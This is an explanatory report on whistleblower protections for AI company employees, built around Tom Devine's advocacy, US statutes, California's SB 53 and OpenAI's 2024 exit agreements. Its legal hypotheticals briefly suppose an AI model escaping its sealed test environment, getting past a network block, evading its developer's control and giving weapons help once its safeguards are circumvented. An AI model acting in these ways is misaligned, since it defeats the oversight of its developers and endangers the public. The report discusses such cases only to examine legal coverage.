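# Tom Devine on Whistleblower Protections for AI Company Employees

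## Who Tom Devine is and how he thinks whistleblower law should work

Tom Devine is an American lawyer and the legal director of the Government Accountability Project, a nonprofit in Washington, D.C. that represents whistleblowers and campaigns for laws to protect them. Much of his work has concerned federal agencies and industries such as nuclear power. People began publicly debating similar protection for those who build AI systems in 2024, after a dispute over the agreements that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign. In May 2025, members of both parties in Congress introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act. Devine's record is a useful place to start in judging the bill because he has spent more than four decades campaigning for such laws and watching how courts treat them.

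A whistleblower is a person who reports wrongdoing or danger that they learned of through their work. Retaliation is an employer's punishment for that report, such as firing, demoting, threatening or blacklisting the person. Laws against retaliation cover only protected disclosures, which are reports whose content and recipient both fall within the statute. An engineer may therefore have protection for a warning to a regulator but not for the same warning to a newspaper. A mistaken report can usually still qualify if the employee had good grounds for it, a standard known as reasonable belief.

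These definitions matter a great deal in the United States because a private employer can usually dismiss a worker for any reason or none, unless a statute or a court-made exception forbids it. An employee whose warning is covered by neither generally has no case, even if the warning was accurate.

### Career

Devine entered Antioch law school in 1977, the same year that the Institute for Policy Studies, a Washington think tank, founded the Government Accountability Project. As a student, he organised a legal clinic that helped revive the organisation. Devine (2007), in *Corporate Whistleblower Laws at the Department of Labor*, says he became its legal director in January 1979, before he graduated in 1980. After graduating, he took charge of the group's substantive work, including its litigation, investigations and lobbying.

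Counts of the people helped by Devine and his organisation vary. Devine (2009) told a House committee in *The Whistleblower Protection Enhancement Act* that the organisation had "formally or informally" helped over 5,000 whistleblowers, though "informally" could cover anything from substantial help to very little. Devine (2017) raised the figure to over 8,000 in *Whistleblower Protection Since Passage of the Whistleblower Protection Enhancement Act* and also cited campaigns to pass 34 laws. Biographies credit Devine himself with helping over 7,000 people. Just Security's *Tom Devine* lists 34 laws that he helped to pass or defend, while the *Acknowledgments* of the Tech Worker Handbook, a guide for technology employees, list 36. All of these numbers appear to come from his own organisation.

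### The Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 and its repair in 2012

Congress first protected federal employees from retaliation in the Civil Service Reform Act of 1978. The Office of Special Counsel was to investigate complaints and support employees whose complaints had merit, and the Merit Systems Protection Board, an administrative tribunal, would hear the cases. From 1982, a single court, the Federal Circuit, heard the appeals.

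By the mid-1980s Devine thought that this system was hurting the people it existed to help. Devine and Aplin (1986) wrote in *Abuse of Authority* that the Special Counsel's office had "disintegrated into an effective weapon against the intended beneficiaries". In May 1986, Multinational Monitor (1987) reported, the Board ruled that an agency could fire a whistleblower who had already proved illegal retaliation, provided that it "could have" fired the person anyway. The Supreme Court's test was whether the employer "would have" done so. The Board's test encouraged managers to look for a reason after the fact, and a determined manager could find one for almost any employee.

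Devine spent four years on the campaign for the Whistleblower Protection Act, which Congress passed unanimously in 1989, largely to overrule the Federal Circuit. The court had made so many exceptions that Congress changed the law to protect "any" disclosure instead of "a" disclosure. He spent two more years on amendments that passed in 1994. Devine (1999), in *The Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989*, saw "encouraging patterns" since the amendments, but ten years later he told the House committee that "my baby grew up to be Frankenstein."

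In between, a series of rulings had interpreted "any" narrowly. In 1995 the Federal Circuit withdrew protection from employees who took their concern to a co-worker or supervisor who might be a wrongdoer, though most employees tell a supervisor first. In 1998 it excluded disclosures that employees made as part of their job, which left inspectors and auditors unprotected when they did their work. A 2000 ruling protected only the first person to expose a problem, so anyone who came forward to support a colleague was unprotected.

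Devine sounds most exasperated when he describes the case of John White, an Air Force employee who reported the misuse of funds in a duplicate education project. An independent review agreed with White, and the Secretary of the Air Force cancelled the programme. But a local official stripped White of all duties and moved him to a temporary metal office in the Nevada desert. White won three times before the Board. In 1999 the Federal Circuit sent the case back, holding that officials are presumed to act properly unless there is "irrefragable proof", meaning proof that is impossible to refute, that they did not. In 2004 the court softened the wording to whether reasonable people could debate the agency's error. White lost on that test too, because the Air Force had hired a consultant who disagreed with him. Devine said that after the 1999 ruling his organisation felt obliged to warn callers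 that a lawsuit would probably end in a formal ruling in favour of the people who had harassed them.

Devine's other main evidence is the win rate. He gave the figures below in May 2009, except for the last row, which he gave in 2017.

| Tribunal | Period | Rulings for whistleblowers |
|---|---|---|
| Merit Systems Protection Board | 1979 to 1988 | 4 in the first 2,000 cases |
| Federal Circuit | 1982 to 1989 | 2 in all |
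| Federal Circuit | October 1994 to May 2009 | 3 of 212 |
| Merit Systems Protection Board | 2000 to May 2009 | 3 of 56 |
| The Board's administrative judges | as of 2017 | 2 to 5 per cent, depending on the year |

These numbers mostly count decisions on the merits and so omit settlements. Employers have most reason to settle the cases they expect to lose, so even a fair tribunal could show a low win rate. Devine's own data limit how much this can explain, at least for cases that had reached the Board. Of 146 new whistleblower cases in 2006, only 18 ended through settlement, withdrawal or late filing combined. Strong cases may have settled before anyone filed at the Board, but that cannot explain White, where the agency had conceded that the whistleblower was right.

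Devine thought the Board failed because its administrative judges had no independence from political pressure and their performance reviews rewarded them for closing cases within 120 days. That schedule suits a dispute over a reprimand but not one over large-scale fraud. After five weeks of a fraud trial, one judge told Devine that it was "like a snake trying to swallow an elephant."

Repairing the law took over a decade of lobbying by a coalition that grew to more than 400 organisations and companies. A bill that a House committee approved in November 2011 would have restored the original reasonable-belief standard and let employees take major disciplinary cases to a federal district court, according to the Government Accountability Project's *House Oversight Committee Passes Key Federal Whistleblower Protections* (2011). The Whistleblower Protection Enhancement Act, which became law on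 27 November 2012, closed the loopholes in coverage. It also let employees appeal to courts other than the Federal Circuit for a trial period. Congress made this option permanent in 2018, according to Shanna Devine's *A Refreshing Change* (2018), written for the advocacy group Public Citizen. Access to a jury was dropped during the negotiations. The Government Accountability Project's *Legislative Initiatives* lists it first among the changes still needed, ahead of protection against retaliatory investigations and workable rules for temporary relief while a case is pending.

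Robert MacLean's case illustrates both halves of this history. In 2003 MacLean, a federal air marshal, learned that the Transportation Security Administration planned to save money by taking marshals off long-distance flights during a hijacking alert. He complained internally without success, then went to the press, and the agency dropped the plan. Three years later it fired him for disclosing sensitive information, though it had labeled the information sensitive only after he disclosed it. The Supreme Court ruled 7–2 for MacLean in January 2015, holding that an agency's own secrecy rules cannot override the whistleblower statute. The agency took him back, but Devine says that MacLean "still has lost by winning" and that the agency put him in an empty room with no duties for four months and refused him the promotions he had missed while out of work.

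In testimony in 2017, Devine said that employees "no longer have to guess whether they are covered", but he called their rights "a mirage" whenever an agency chose to violate them. He also said that because the 2012 law had made it harder to fire employees, agencies had begun opening criminal investigations of them, which cost less than litigation and frightened them more. A leader of a group of whistleblowers at the Department of Veterans Affairs had testified that all of the group's members, more than 50 people, were under criminal investigation.

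### Jury trials for corporate whistleblowers

The older problem for corporate employees was that most had no federal whistleblower statute to protect them. Among the whistleblower laws Devine lists that give access to a jury, those from before 2002 dealt with banking and with fraud against the government. None of them covered an accountant who warned that a company was deceiving its shareholders. Devine (2002) testified to the Senate as it considered a response to the collapse of the energy company Enron. He pointed to Sherron Watkins, whose warning of the coming disaster Enron's chief had ignored.

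The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 gave whistleblower protection to some 40 million employees of publicly traded companies. An employee first complains to the Labor Department, whose safety agency, OSHA, investigates. If the department does not reach a final decision in time, the employee can file a new case in federal court. Devine treated this right to go to court as the important part, and his organisation pressed for it in one industry after another. Congress gave it to nuclear workers in 2005, to workers in trucking, rail and transit and at defence contractors in 2007, and to some 20 million workers in the manufacture and sale of consumer goods in 2008. All eight whistleblower laws that Congress passed from 2002 to early 2009 gave employees a way to get a jury trial.

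Opponents said jury trials would clog the courts and managers would be too afraid of lawsuits to discipline anyone. Devine answered the first objection with the early record of Sarbanes-Oxley. In three years, 491 employees filed complaints, OSHA resolved 361 of them, and only 54 people went on to court, an average of 18 a year. Over the same period, the federal agency for employment discrimination handled about 217,000 complaints. He attributed the low number of court cases to cost, since people who have lost their jobs can rarely pay for an administrative case and then a trial.

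The 54 court filings answer the objection that the law would flood the courts, but they are little evidence of whether it helped employees, and they don't show that whistleblowers do better in front of juries. Other figures from those three years are discouraging: OSHA found for the employee in only 13 of the 361 cases it resolved, and the Labor Department's judges did so in 6 of 93 appeals. If anything, the courts avoided a flood of cases because most employees were kept out by the cost.

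The Government Accountability Project acknowledged in a 2008 report that Sarbanes-Oxley had not been the "breakthrough" people expected, and defended the sector-by-sector campaign as necessary until Congress adopted one uniform law for the private sector. The drawback of that method is that workers in a new industry start with no protection unless a law written for other workers happens to cover them.

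### Rights on paper and rights in court

Both campaigns share an idea that Devine and Aplin had already stated in their 1986 article, that "rights are not meaningful unless victims can enforce their violations in the courts." They call a right "soft" if it depends on an official's willingness to act, because the official may be timid or may answer to the people the employee has accused. Two years later, they expressed the same thesis in the title "Whistleblower Protection: The Gap between the Law and Reality". *The Corporate Whistleblower's Survival Guide*, a 2011 handbook by Devine and Tarek Maassarani, addressed the problem for corporate employees.

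Devine holds that a weak whistleblower law can do harm, because it encourages people to come forward with a promise of safety and then, when they lose, gives the retaliation an official endorsement that the employer could not otherwise have obtained. He called the 1989 Act, as the courts had left it, potential whistleblowers' "best reason to look the other way". In 2009 he proposed "seamless coverage and normal access to court" as the remedy, and said that three earlier statutes had failed because Congress left out both. He has also fought secrecy agreements in government and has detailed views on the burden of proof. In his account, one purpose of whistleblower protection is a "freedom to warn", so that people can prevent a disaster rather than only protest about it afterwards.

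Devine himself provides the best evidence against the strong form of this view. By 2017 the Special Counsel's office, the "weapon" of 1986, had become his organisation's first choice for clients. Under a new head, Carolyn Lerner, it had obtained 164 stays of retaliation since 2014, and Devine estimated that it had saved careers or stopped reprisals for more than 500 people. So a good official can make a soft right worth having. Devine replied that only 5.2 per cent of those who complained to the office got any corrective action, and that it had filed just two formal complaints in whistleblower cases since 2011, which left almost no precedents for others to rely on. That seems right, though 5.2 per cent was still nearly double the rate he gave for the agencies that handle private-sector and military cases.

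### His public record on AI

Devine does not appear to have made any public statement about AI companies or their employees. The Tech Worker Handbook lists him among its lawyers and includes a biography, but no comment from him. AIWI's *Government Accountability Project*, an entry in a directory of help for AI whistleblowers, describes his organisation as lacking "a strong background in tech or AI whistleblowing" and quotes a 2024 statement by his colleague Dana Gold. Gold called workers at privately held companies like OpenAI "very vulnerable legally", because no single law protects private employees who report the whole range of serious abuses. She thought Congress was unlikely to fix this and suggested that the industry adopt professional ethics standards, as engineers and doctors have. The reasoning in Devine's 1986 article implies that such standards would be a soft right unless an employee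 could enforce them in court, though he has not said so himself.

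## Which warnings existing law protects, and which it leaves out

Suppose an engineer at an AI company comes to believe that a model could escape the sealed-off computers on which the company tests it. No law forbids the test. The engineer tells a manager, who does nothing, then a regulator, and finally a reporter. Whether the company may fire the engineer at any of these points depends on who is speaking, what the warning is about and who receives it. American statutes differ on all three. To be protected, a warning must meet every requirement of a single statute, so the engineer can't combine one law that covers the job with another that covers the recipient.

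### Federal law

The Whistleblower Protection Act, which Devine spent four years campaigning for, would suit this engineer's warning well, but it does not cover private employees. It protects federal employees who reasonably believe they have evidence of a "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety", according to the Institute for Law & AI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*. The Act applies even if nobody has broken a law. A scientist at a government laboratory who found the same flaw could report it, and might be able to go to the press, as the air marshal Robert MacLean did.

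No general federal statute protects whistleblowers at AI companies. In TechTarget's June 2024 article *Catastrophic AI risks highlight need for whistleblower laws*, Stephen Kohn, a whistleblower lawyer in Washington, counted some 60 federal whistleblower laws. They cover subjects such as meat safety, airline safety and tax evasion, and none was written for AI.

The best federal option is usually securities law, which has strong protections but is aimed at securities violations rather than AI risks. Sarbanes-Oxley covers employees of publicly traded companies who report shareholder fraud or breaches of Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rules. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 protects people who report a securities violation to the SEC. The law professor Hannah Bloch-Wehba explains in *Can Whistleblowing Save Tech?* (2023) that technology workers find Dodd-Frank attractive because it covers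 potential as well as proven violations and still applies if the SEC never acts on the report. The SEC can also pay a whistleblower 10 to 30 per cent of what it collects when the penalties exceed $1 million, though its awards fell steeply to $60 million in the 2025 fiscal year, according to the law firm Debevoise's *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026).

To use either law, the engineer would have to present a warning about a model as a warning that the company had misled investors. That could work if the company had told investors that it contained its models securely and the engineer had test results showing otherwise. If the company had told investors nothing about containment, the engineer would probably have nothing to report under either law, however dangerous the model was.

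Labour law offers narrower protection. The National Labor Relations Act protects employees who act together for "mutual aid or protection", and Bloch-Wehba describes technology workers who used it successfully after employers fired them for organising. The Act is poorly suited to an engineer who goes alone to a manager with a concern about a model.

### State law before the AI statutes

Most companies that build the most advanced models are headquartered in California, so the Institute for Law & AI considers California Labor Code section 1102.5 the most important existing law for their employees. It protects public and private employees who report a violation of any federal, state or local law or regulation, either to a government agency or inside the company. The law covers the engineer's job and two of the chosen recipients, but the engineer has no violation to report.

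The Institute for Law & AI illustrates the gap with the example of a company that releases a model despite what its own tests show. In those tests, the model gives very effective help with making a biological weapon after some effort to get around its safeguards. Section 1102.5 would not protect an employee who told the government about this unless the release broke some law.

Illinois has filled this gap for all employees. The Illinois General Assembly's *Retaliation for certain disclosures prohibited*, a section of the state's Whistleblower Act, protects an employee who gives information in court or to a public body's investigation with a good-faith belief that the employer's practice "poses a substantial and specific danger to employees, public health, or safety". Another part of the section, which appears in FindLaw's *Retaliation for certain disclosures prohibited*, extends this protection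 to an employee who tells a supervisor. New York Labor Law section 740 applies much the same test to reports to a supervisor or a public body.

In the test, "substantial" excludes trivial harm and "specific" excludes general alarm. An engineer who said only that advanced AI was likely to end badly would presumably fail the test, while one with a log of the model getting past a network block would have a good argument. The test doesn't require a minimum number of deaths. It is the best standard available to the engineer, but it applies in states where fewer AI companies are based.

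### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, took effect at the start of 2026 and was the first state AI law to protect employees who warn of a danger without alleging a legal violation. It applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained or begun to train a model using more than 10^26 computing operations.

Its central term is "catastrophic risk". This means a "foreseeable and material risk" that the developer's activities will play a material part in a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or that causes over $1 billion in property damage or loss. The incident must also involve a model doing at least one of the following:

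- giving expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out, with no meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" resulting from such a risk, or that the company has violated the Act.

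The engineer's warning is clearly of the third kind, since a model that leaves its test environment has evaded its developer's control. But the definition also requires the engineer to have a reason to think that the escape could lead to mass casualties or a billion dollars of damage. The Act requires this outcome to be foreseeable and material, but not likely, which makes the requirement easier to meet. Still, no one knows how a court would apply "foreseeable" and "material" to an event without precedent.

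Other dangers are not covered at all. The Institute for Law & AI, writing about an earlier draft, gave the example of a model that helps terrorists build conventional explosives. The final text has the same gap because its list of weapons omits conventional explosives. Ben Gantt, a Harvard law student writing for the blog OnLabor, points to models that form emotional attachments with users and contribute to psychotic episodes. That could qualify as a substantial and specific danger to public health under Illinois law, but probably not as a catastrophic risk under California law.

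SB 53 is even stricter about who may speak. It protects only a "covered employee", meaning one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". An engineer who runs containment tests probably qualifies, but a colleague who works on training data and notices the same flaw probably doesn't. The earlier draft had included contractors and unpaid advisers, coverage that the Institute for Law & AI called "close to ideal". Legislators then lowered the casualty threshold from 100 people to 50 but cut the list of protected people to risk staff. California's special protection therefore excludes people with other jobs, the opposite of the Federal Circuit's 1998 ruling, which went against inspectors and auditors.

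Employees who qualify get fairly good terms in court. They must show that their warning was more likely than not a contributing factor in the retaliation, and the company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way regardless. A judge can temporarily halt the retaliation and must consider how it might frighten other employees. The Act also lets a court award attorney's fees to an employee who wins, but it does not expressly provide compensation for lost pay or distress. Two whistleblower lawyers criticise this omission in Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* (2026), arguing that few people can afford to risk their livelihood without a way to recover what they lose.

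Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also run an anonymous internal channel for covered employees, with monthly updates to the person who reported and quarterly reports to directors. Sophie Luskin (2025) criticizes the Act in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, but credits it for this channel and for requiring companies to tell employees their rights. However, risk staff can use the channel if they have a good-faith belief, while the ban on retaliation protects them only if they have reasonable cause. A sincere employee with thin evidence may therefore use the channel and still lack protection if the company identifies them.

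SB 53 may also help employees who fall outside its narrow definition of a covered employee. It requires large developers to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk, including the risk that a model gets around oversight while the company uses it internally. A company that skipped a containment check promised in its plan would break the law, and any employee who reported this could rely on section 1102.5, a right that SB 53 expressly preserves for people who are not covered employees. So the engineer has reason to read the company's published plan before concluding that no law applies. As with securities law, however, the protection depends on what the company has promised, and a vague plan is hard to violate.

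### What New York and Illinois added

New York's RAISE Act, the state's law on frontier developers, adds no employee protections. Legislators removed them during an earlier amendment, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The omission matters less because section 740 already covers dangerous practices as well as illegal ones. When the RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, New York employees will also be able to report violations of the new legal duties it creates.

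The Illinois General Assembly did include employees in its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which takes effect on 1 January 2027. The act copies most of California's language, including the 50-person threshold and the restriction to risk staff. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) presents the anonymous channel with monthly updates as an advance on California, but California's SB 53 already requires one. The actual addition is that covered employees may also report to the state's emergency management agency.

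Enforcement is weaker than in California. The Illinois Act gives individuals no right to sue and does not list retaliation among the violations for which the attorney general can seek penalties. It also lacks California's provisions on proof, fees and temporary relief. On its own, it would be a good example of what Devine and Aplin called a soft right in 1986, and perhaps softer than the ones they described, since even a willing official could not seek a penalty for retaliation. But employees can also rely on the general Whistleblower Act. SB 315 leaves that law intact and, according to the official summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, amends it to cover good-faith reports of violations of the new law. An Illinois engineer would do better to start with the older statute, which has no casualty threshold and covers every employee.

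### The manager, the regulator and the reporter

The table applies these laws to the engineer's three conversations. Each state row assumes that the engineer works in that state.

| Law | Telling a manager | Telling a regulator | Telling a reporter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower Protection Act | No: private employee | No | No |
| Sarbanes-Oxley | Only about securities violations at a listed company | Same | No |
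| Dodd-Frank | No | Only the SEC, about securities violations | No |
| California section 1102.5 | Only if the company broke a law | Same | No |
| California SB 53 | Yes, for risk staff warning of catastrophic risk | Same, to the attorney general or a federal authority | No |
| New York section 740 | Yes, if the danger is substantial and specific | Same | No |
| Illinois Whistleblower Act | Yes, if the danger is substantial and specific | Same | No |
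| Illinois SB 315, from January 2027 | As SB 53 | As SB 53, plus the state emergency agency | No |

An engineer's protection under SB 53 can depend on which regulator they warn. The law makes California's Office of Emergency Services responsible for receiving reports of critical safety incidents, including reports from the public, but doesn't list it among those to whom a covered employee can safely speak. An engineer who took a warning there could lose protection that they would have kept by writing to the attorney general.

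Trade secrets are a further difficulty at this stage. Federal law gives immunity to someone who reveals a trade secret in confidence to a government official, but only if the purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The immunity doesn't cover a warning about a lawful test. It's unclear whether SB 53's ban on retaliation would stop a company from suing over the test results the engineer handed over.

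None of these statutes protects the engineer's conversation with the reporter. The lawyers writing for Bloomberg Government say that SB 53 stops companies from using confidentiality agreements to bar employees from "speaking publicly", but the text protects only disclosures to the listed officials and colleagues. The Institute for Law & AI points out that public disclosure of a dangerous capability could help others reproduce it, and that a law protecting every disclosure would let a rival hire an employee to obtain a company's secrets. These are reasons to leave out the press, but they are stronger for technical details than for the fact that a company ignored a warning, and the statutes don't distinguish between the two.

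### How exposed are insiders?

Devine's colleague Dana Gold argued in TechTarget that AI company employees are legally vulnerable. Her comments appeared in June 2024, the week that current and former AI employees published the Right to Warn letter. Gold also pointed to a 2022 federal law that requires certain companies to report cyber incidents but has no whistleblower section to help employees enforce it. She feared it would "take a catastrophe" to bring stronger protection.

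Kohn was more hopeful, saying that about 45 states, including California, recognise a public policy exception, a judge-made rule that employers may not fire someone for a reason that offends an important public policy. An employee need not prove that anyone broke a law. Kohn thought an AI developer with "a valid concern that something could have a catastrophic impact" should have protection. But Geoffrey Rapp, a law professor at the University of Toledo, said that under federal law such an employee "would have little protection" without a link to something like securities fraud.

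Kohn and Rapp do not contradict each other, since Kohn was talking about state law and Rapp about federal law. It is harder to say how much a state exception of this kind would help someone who has not yet spoken. It generally requires a clearly established policy, and the Institute for Law & AI says that even an employee with a lawyer often cannot predict whether a court will find one. It also mainly covers dismissal, so it may be little help to someone who is demoted or has their work taken away. Kohn gave no example of a court applying it to a warning about AI. He seems right that the argument was available in 2024, but an engineer could not have relied on it.

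The state laws have since settled part of this. In California, risk staff at frontier developers no longer need the exception to warn the attorney general about a catastrophic danger that breaks no law. SB 53 also contains a legislative finding that advanced AI could pose catastrophic risks, including loss of control. Other employees can cite that finding as public policy, which strengthens Kohn's argument. Gold was too pessimistic about state legislation, since California acted within sixteen months, without waiting for a catastrophe. Rapp's point about federal law still holds. The state protections may not be secure, because President Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 that aims to block states from regulating AI, and SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it.

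### Devin Kim's lawsuit against xAI

A California case may show how much the older law can do. Devin Kim joined xAI, the developer of the chatbot Grok, in 2024 as one of its earliest employees. On 9 June 2026 he sued xAI and its parent company, SpaceX, in Santa Clara County Superior Court. A law firm's summary, Blumenthal Nordrehaug Bhowmik De Blouw's *Former xAI Engineer Sues After Being Fired for Raising Grok Safety Concerns*, sets out his allegations. Kim says he repeatedly warned xAI's leaders that Grok lacked adequate safeguards against discrimination, misinformation and weapons-related outputs. He says the company fired him in September 2025, days before he was due to present his safety findings to them, and that he lost equity as a result. He wants compensatory and punitive damages and a declaration that the companies acted unlawfully. No court appears to have ruled on his claims yet.

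Kim probably cannot use SB 53, because it took effect about three months after he lost his job. That leaves section 1102.5 and the public policy exception. The Blumenthal Nordrehaug Bhowmik De Blouw summary describes section 1102.5 as covering any threat to public health or safety, but the Legislature's digest of SB 53 describes it as covering violations of law, as does the Institute for Law & AI. On that reading, Kim's warnings about discrimination have a better chance of protection than his warnings about weapons, because discrimination is often already illegal. The weapons warnings are closer to the engineer's problem, because Kim would need to identify a law that he reasonably believed xAI was breaking, or persuade the court that firing someone for such a warning offends public policy.

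## Agreements that silence employees: OpenAI in 2024 and the Right to Warn letter

The laws in the previous section mostly help an employee who has already spoken, but a company can use a contract to discourage employees from speaking at all. A nondisclosure agreement forbids a person to reveal an employer's confidential information. An engineer who has signed only this kind of agreement may call the company reckless but may not publish the test results that show it. A nondisparagement agreement forbids a person to criticise the company, even on the basis of public facts, such as those reported in a newspaper.

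Courts would probably refuse to enforce many broad agreements against someone who reports wrongdoing to the government, but employees may not know that. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, examined the problem in *Protections for Whistleblowers and Others* (2026). GAO staff interviewed officials at four agencies and specialists from six organisations that advise whistleblowers or employers. Most specialists said unclear or overly restrictive agreements discourage reports if they don't say which channels remain open. They explained that even an unenforceable agreement can discourage reports because employees fear breaking it. Some employees need a lawyer to understand their legal position, and two specialists said the fees discourage people.

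Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, describe this as a GAO finding, but it is the opinion of the people GAO interviewed. GAO did not measure how many reports such agreements had prevented. Still, the reasoning is persuasive. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, similarly note that the threat of a lawsuit can deter someone even if the company would eventually lose.

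### Devine and the government's secrecy agreements

The secrecy agreements Devine has fought were government ones, which employees had to sign before they could see classified information. Two of the forms, including Standard Form 189, set out the employee's duty of confidentiality and the penalties for unauthorised disclosure, according to a 1989 Supreme Court opinion in the online archive Leagle. In 1987 the Defense Department tried to make Ernest Fitzgerald, who had exposed fraud and waste at the Pentagon, sign a government-wide agreement. It would have stopped him from giving information to Congress, according to a 2026 letter from Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican who has long championed whistleblowers.

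Grassley responded with an amendment to a 1988 spending law that barred agencies from spending public money to implement or enforce any secrecy agreement that lacked a notice of whistleblower rights. Congress has repeated the ban in almost every spending law since, and made it permanent in the Whistleblower Protection Enhancement Act of 2012, which Devine's organisation had campaigned for. Devine used Fitzgerald's phrase for whistleblowing, "committing the truth", in the subtitle of his 2011 handbook.

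PEER, a group that supports public employees, gives the wording of the notice in *Whistleblower Protection Enhancement Act Anti-Gag Language* (2015). The notice tells employees that the agreement does not override their existing rights to communicate with Congress or to report to an inspector general or the Office of Special Counsel. Those rights cover reports of a substantial and specific danger as well as violations of law. Without the notice, employees may wrongly believe they cannot report, according to the Office of Special Counsel's *OSC's Enforcement of the Anti-Gag Order Provision in Whistleblower Law* (2017).

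Devine explained the principle behind the ban in testimony to a House subcommittee in 2014, while Robert MacLean's case was before the Supreme Court. He argued that only Congress should be able to restrict what federal employees disclose to the public. Otherwise, he said, "wrongdoers would have the right to gag whistleblowers exposing agency misconduct." He also wanted Congress to be specific about any restriction, because "uncertainty creates an inherent chilling effect" on employees who have to guess at their rights.

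On this view, an agreement that silences employees does harm before the employer punishes anyone. An employee who reads the agreement and says nothing has suffered no retaliation, so they have no case to take to court. A law that only compensates people after retaliation therefore can't solve the problem, however generous the compensation.

Agencies have often ignored the notice requirement. When Grassley reviewed 15 departments in 2014, only the Treasury could document full compliance, and four did not reply. Government Executive (2026) reported in August 2026 that an inspector general had reviewed five nondisclosure agreements at the National Security Agency. None carried the required notice, and four did not mention whistleblower protections. Officials have occasionally faced consequences. After GAO concluded that officials at the housing department had unlawfully stopped a regional director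 from talking to Congress, the department began to recover part of those officials' salaries.

The argument resumed in May 2026, when the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) proposed a standard agreement that any agency could require its employees to sign. OPM's director, Scott Kupor, said in an OPM announcement that private employers routinely require confidentiality agreements and that government "should not be held to a lower standard". The draft included a notice, but Grassley objected that it left out the Office of Special Counsel. He also wanted the notice at the end, next to the signature, so that employees would know they were not signing away their rights. Democracy Forward (2026), a legal group, called the plan a prior restraint, meaning a government restriction on speech before it occurs.

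In November two House Democrats introduced a bill to deny the plan federal funds, according to Wagner (2026) in *OPM's plan to make feds sign NDAs faces new challenge*. Grassley had used the same method in 1988. OPM received around 30,000 comments, mostly hostile, and in December replaced the agreement with a narrower "certification", according to Walker (2026) in *Trump Admin Retreats From Plan to Require Federal Workers to Sign NDAs*.

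### OpenAI's exit terms

Daniel Kokotajlo worked on governance and safety at OpenAI for two years and announced his resignation in April 2024. He refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement, which permanently barred departing employees from criticising the company and from revealing that the agreement existed. Those who refused to sign, or who signed and broke the terms, risked losing their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo* gives the fullest account of the case.

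On 11 May Kokotajlo wrote on the online forum LessWrong that the equity he had given up was about 85 per cent of his family's net worth. News outlets valued the equity at $1.7 million to $2 million. He said he wanted to keep his "ability to criticize the company in the future", though he was not yet sure what he would say. He was still bound by the confidentiality terms he had accepted when he joined.

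Kelsey Piper of Vox published an investigation of the agreements on 17 May. The next day OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would not cancel any former employee's vested equity. He apologised and said he had not known about the provisions for taking equity back, but Vox reported that OpenAI's senior leaders, including Altman, had approved them. OpenAI then said in a memo that it had never cancelled vested equity and never would. It promised to drop nondisparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and to release former employees from existing clauses unless they were mutual.

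If the memo is right, OpenAI never had to carry out its threat. AIWI traces the terms back to 2017 and cites an estimate that more than 500 people may have signed. The public did not know the terms' scope until Kokotajlo refused to sign. The case is the best evidence in the AI industry for Devine's view that a gag silences people before anyone is punished, though nobody knows how many signers had anything critical to say.

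The equity also let OpenAI enforce the agreement without going to court. If it had cancelled someone's stake, the former employee would have had to sue to get it back. Sayidali and colleagues add that equity in private AI companies is usually hard to sell except in sales the company controls, so employees depend on the company's goodwill even after they have earned their shares.

Anthropic, a rival developer, also removed nondisparagement terms from its standard severance agreements in 2024 and said it would not enforce the old ones. These changes were voluntary, and as Bullock and Arnold point out, OpenAI's promise did not stop any other company from writing the same terms.

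### The Right to Warn letter

On 4 June 2024, thirteen people published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven were current or former employees of OpenAI, and two were current or former employees of Google DeepMind. Six of the OpenAI signatories were anonymous, and four of those six still worked there. Kokotajlo signed under his own name. Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor, represented the group without charge. The prominent AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

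The signatories said that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns, and that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help because many of the risks broke no law. They asked advanced AI companies to:

- stop enforcing agreements that prevent criticism of the company over risks;
- create an anonymous process for reporting concerns;
- support a culture of open criticism;
- refrain from retaliating against employees who share confidential information about risks.

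OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial". It also pointed to an anonymous hotline and a new safety committee. Google did not comment.

The letter attracted criticism for its lack of detail. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* (2024) noted that Kokotajlo's only specific complaint to the *New York Times* was that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine without proper testing. Microsoft denied this. Platformer acknowledged that the agreements might explain why the group said so little. That is plausible, at least for Kokotajlo, because the older confidentiality terms still limited the evidence he could offer, even though he had kept his right to criticise OpenAI. But it also means that outsiders could not tell from the letter whether the signatories had serious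 evidence for their worries.

### The complaint to the SEC

A month later, in a letter dated 1 July 2024, lawyers for one or more anonymous whistleblowers asked the Securities and Exchange Commission to investigate whether OpenAI's agreements with employees had broken the law. Grassley's office gave a copy to the Associated Press, and ABC News published the AP's report as *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*. The lead lawyer was Stephen Kohn, who had argued in June that state law might protect AI employees.

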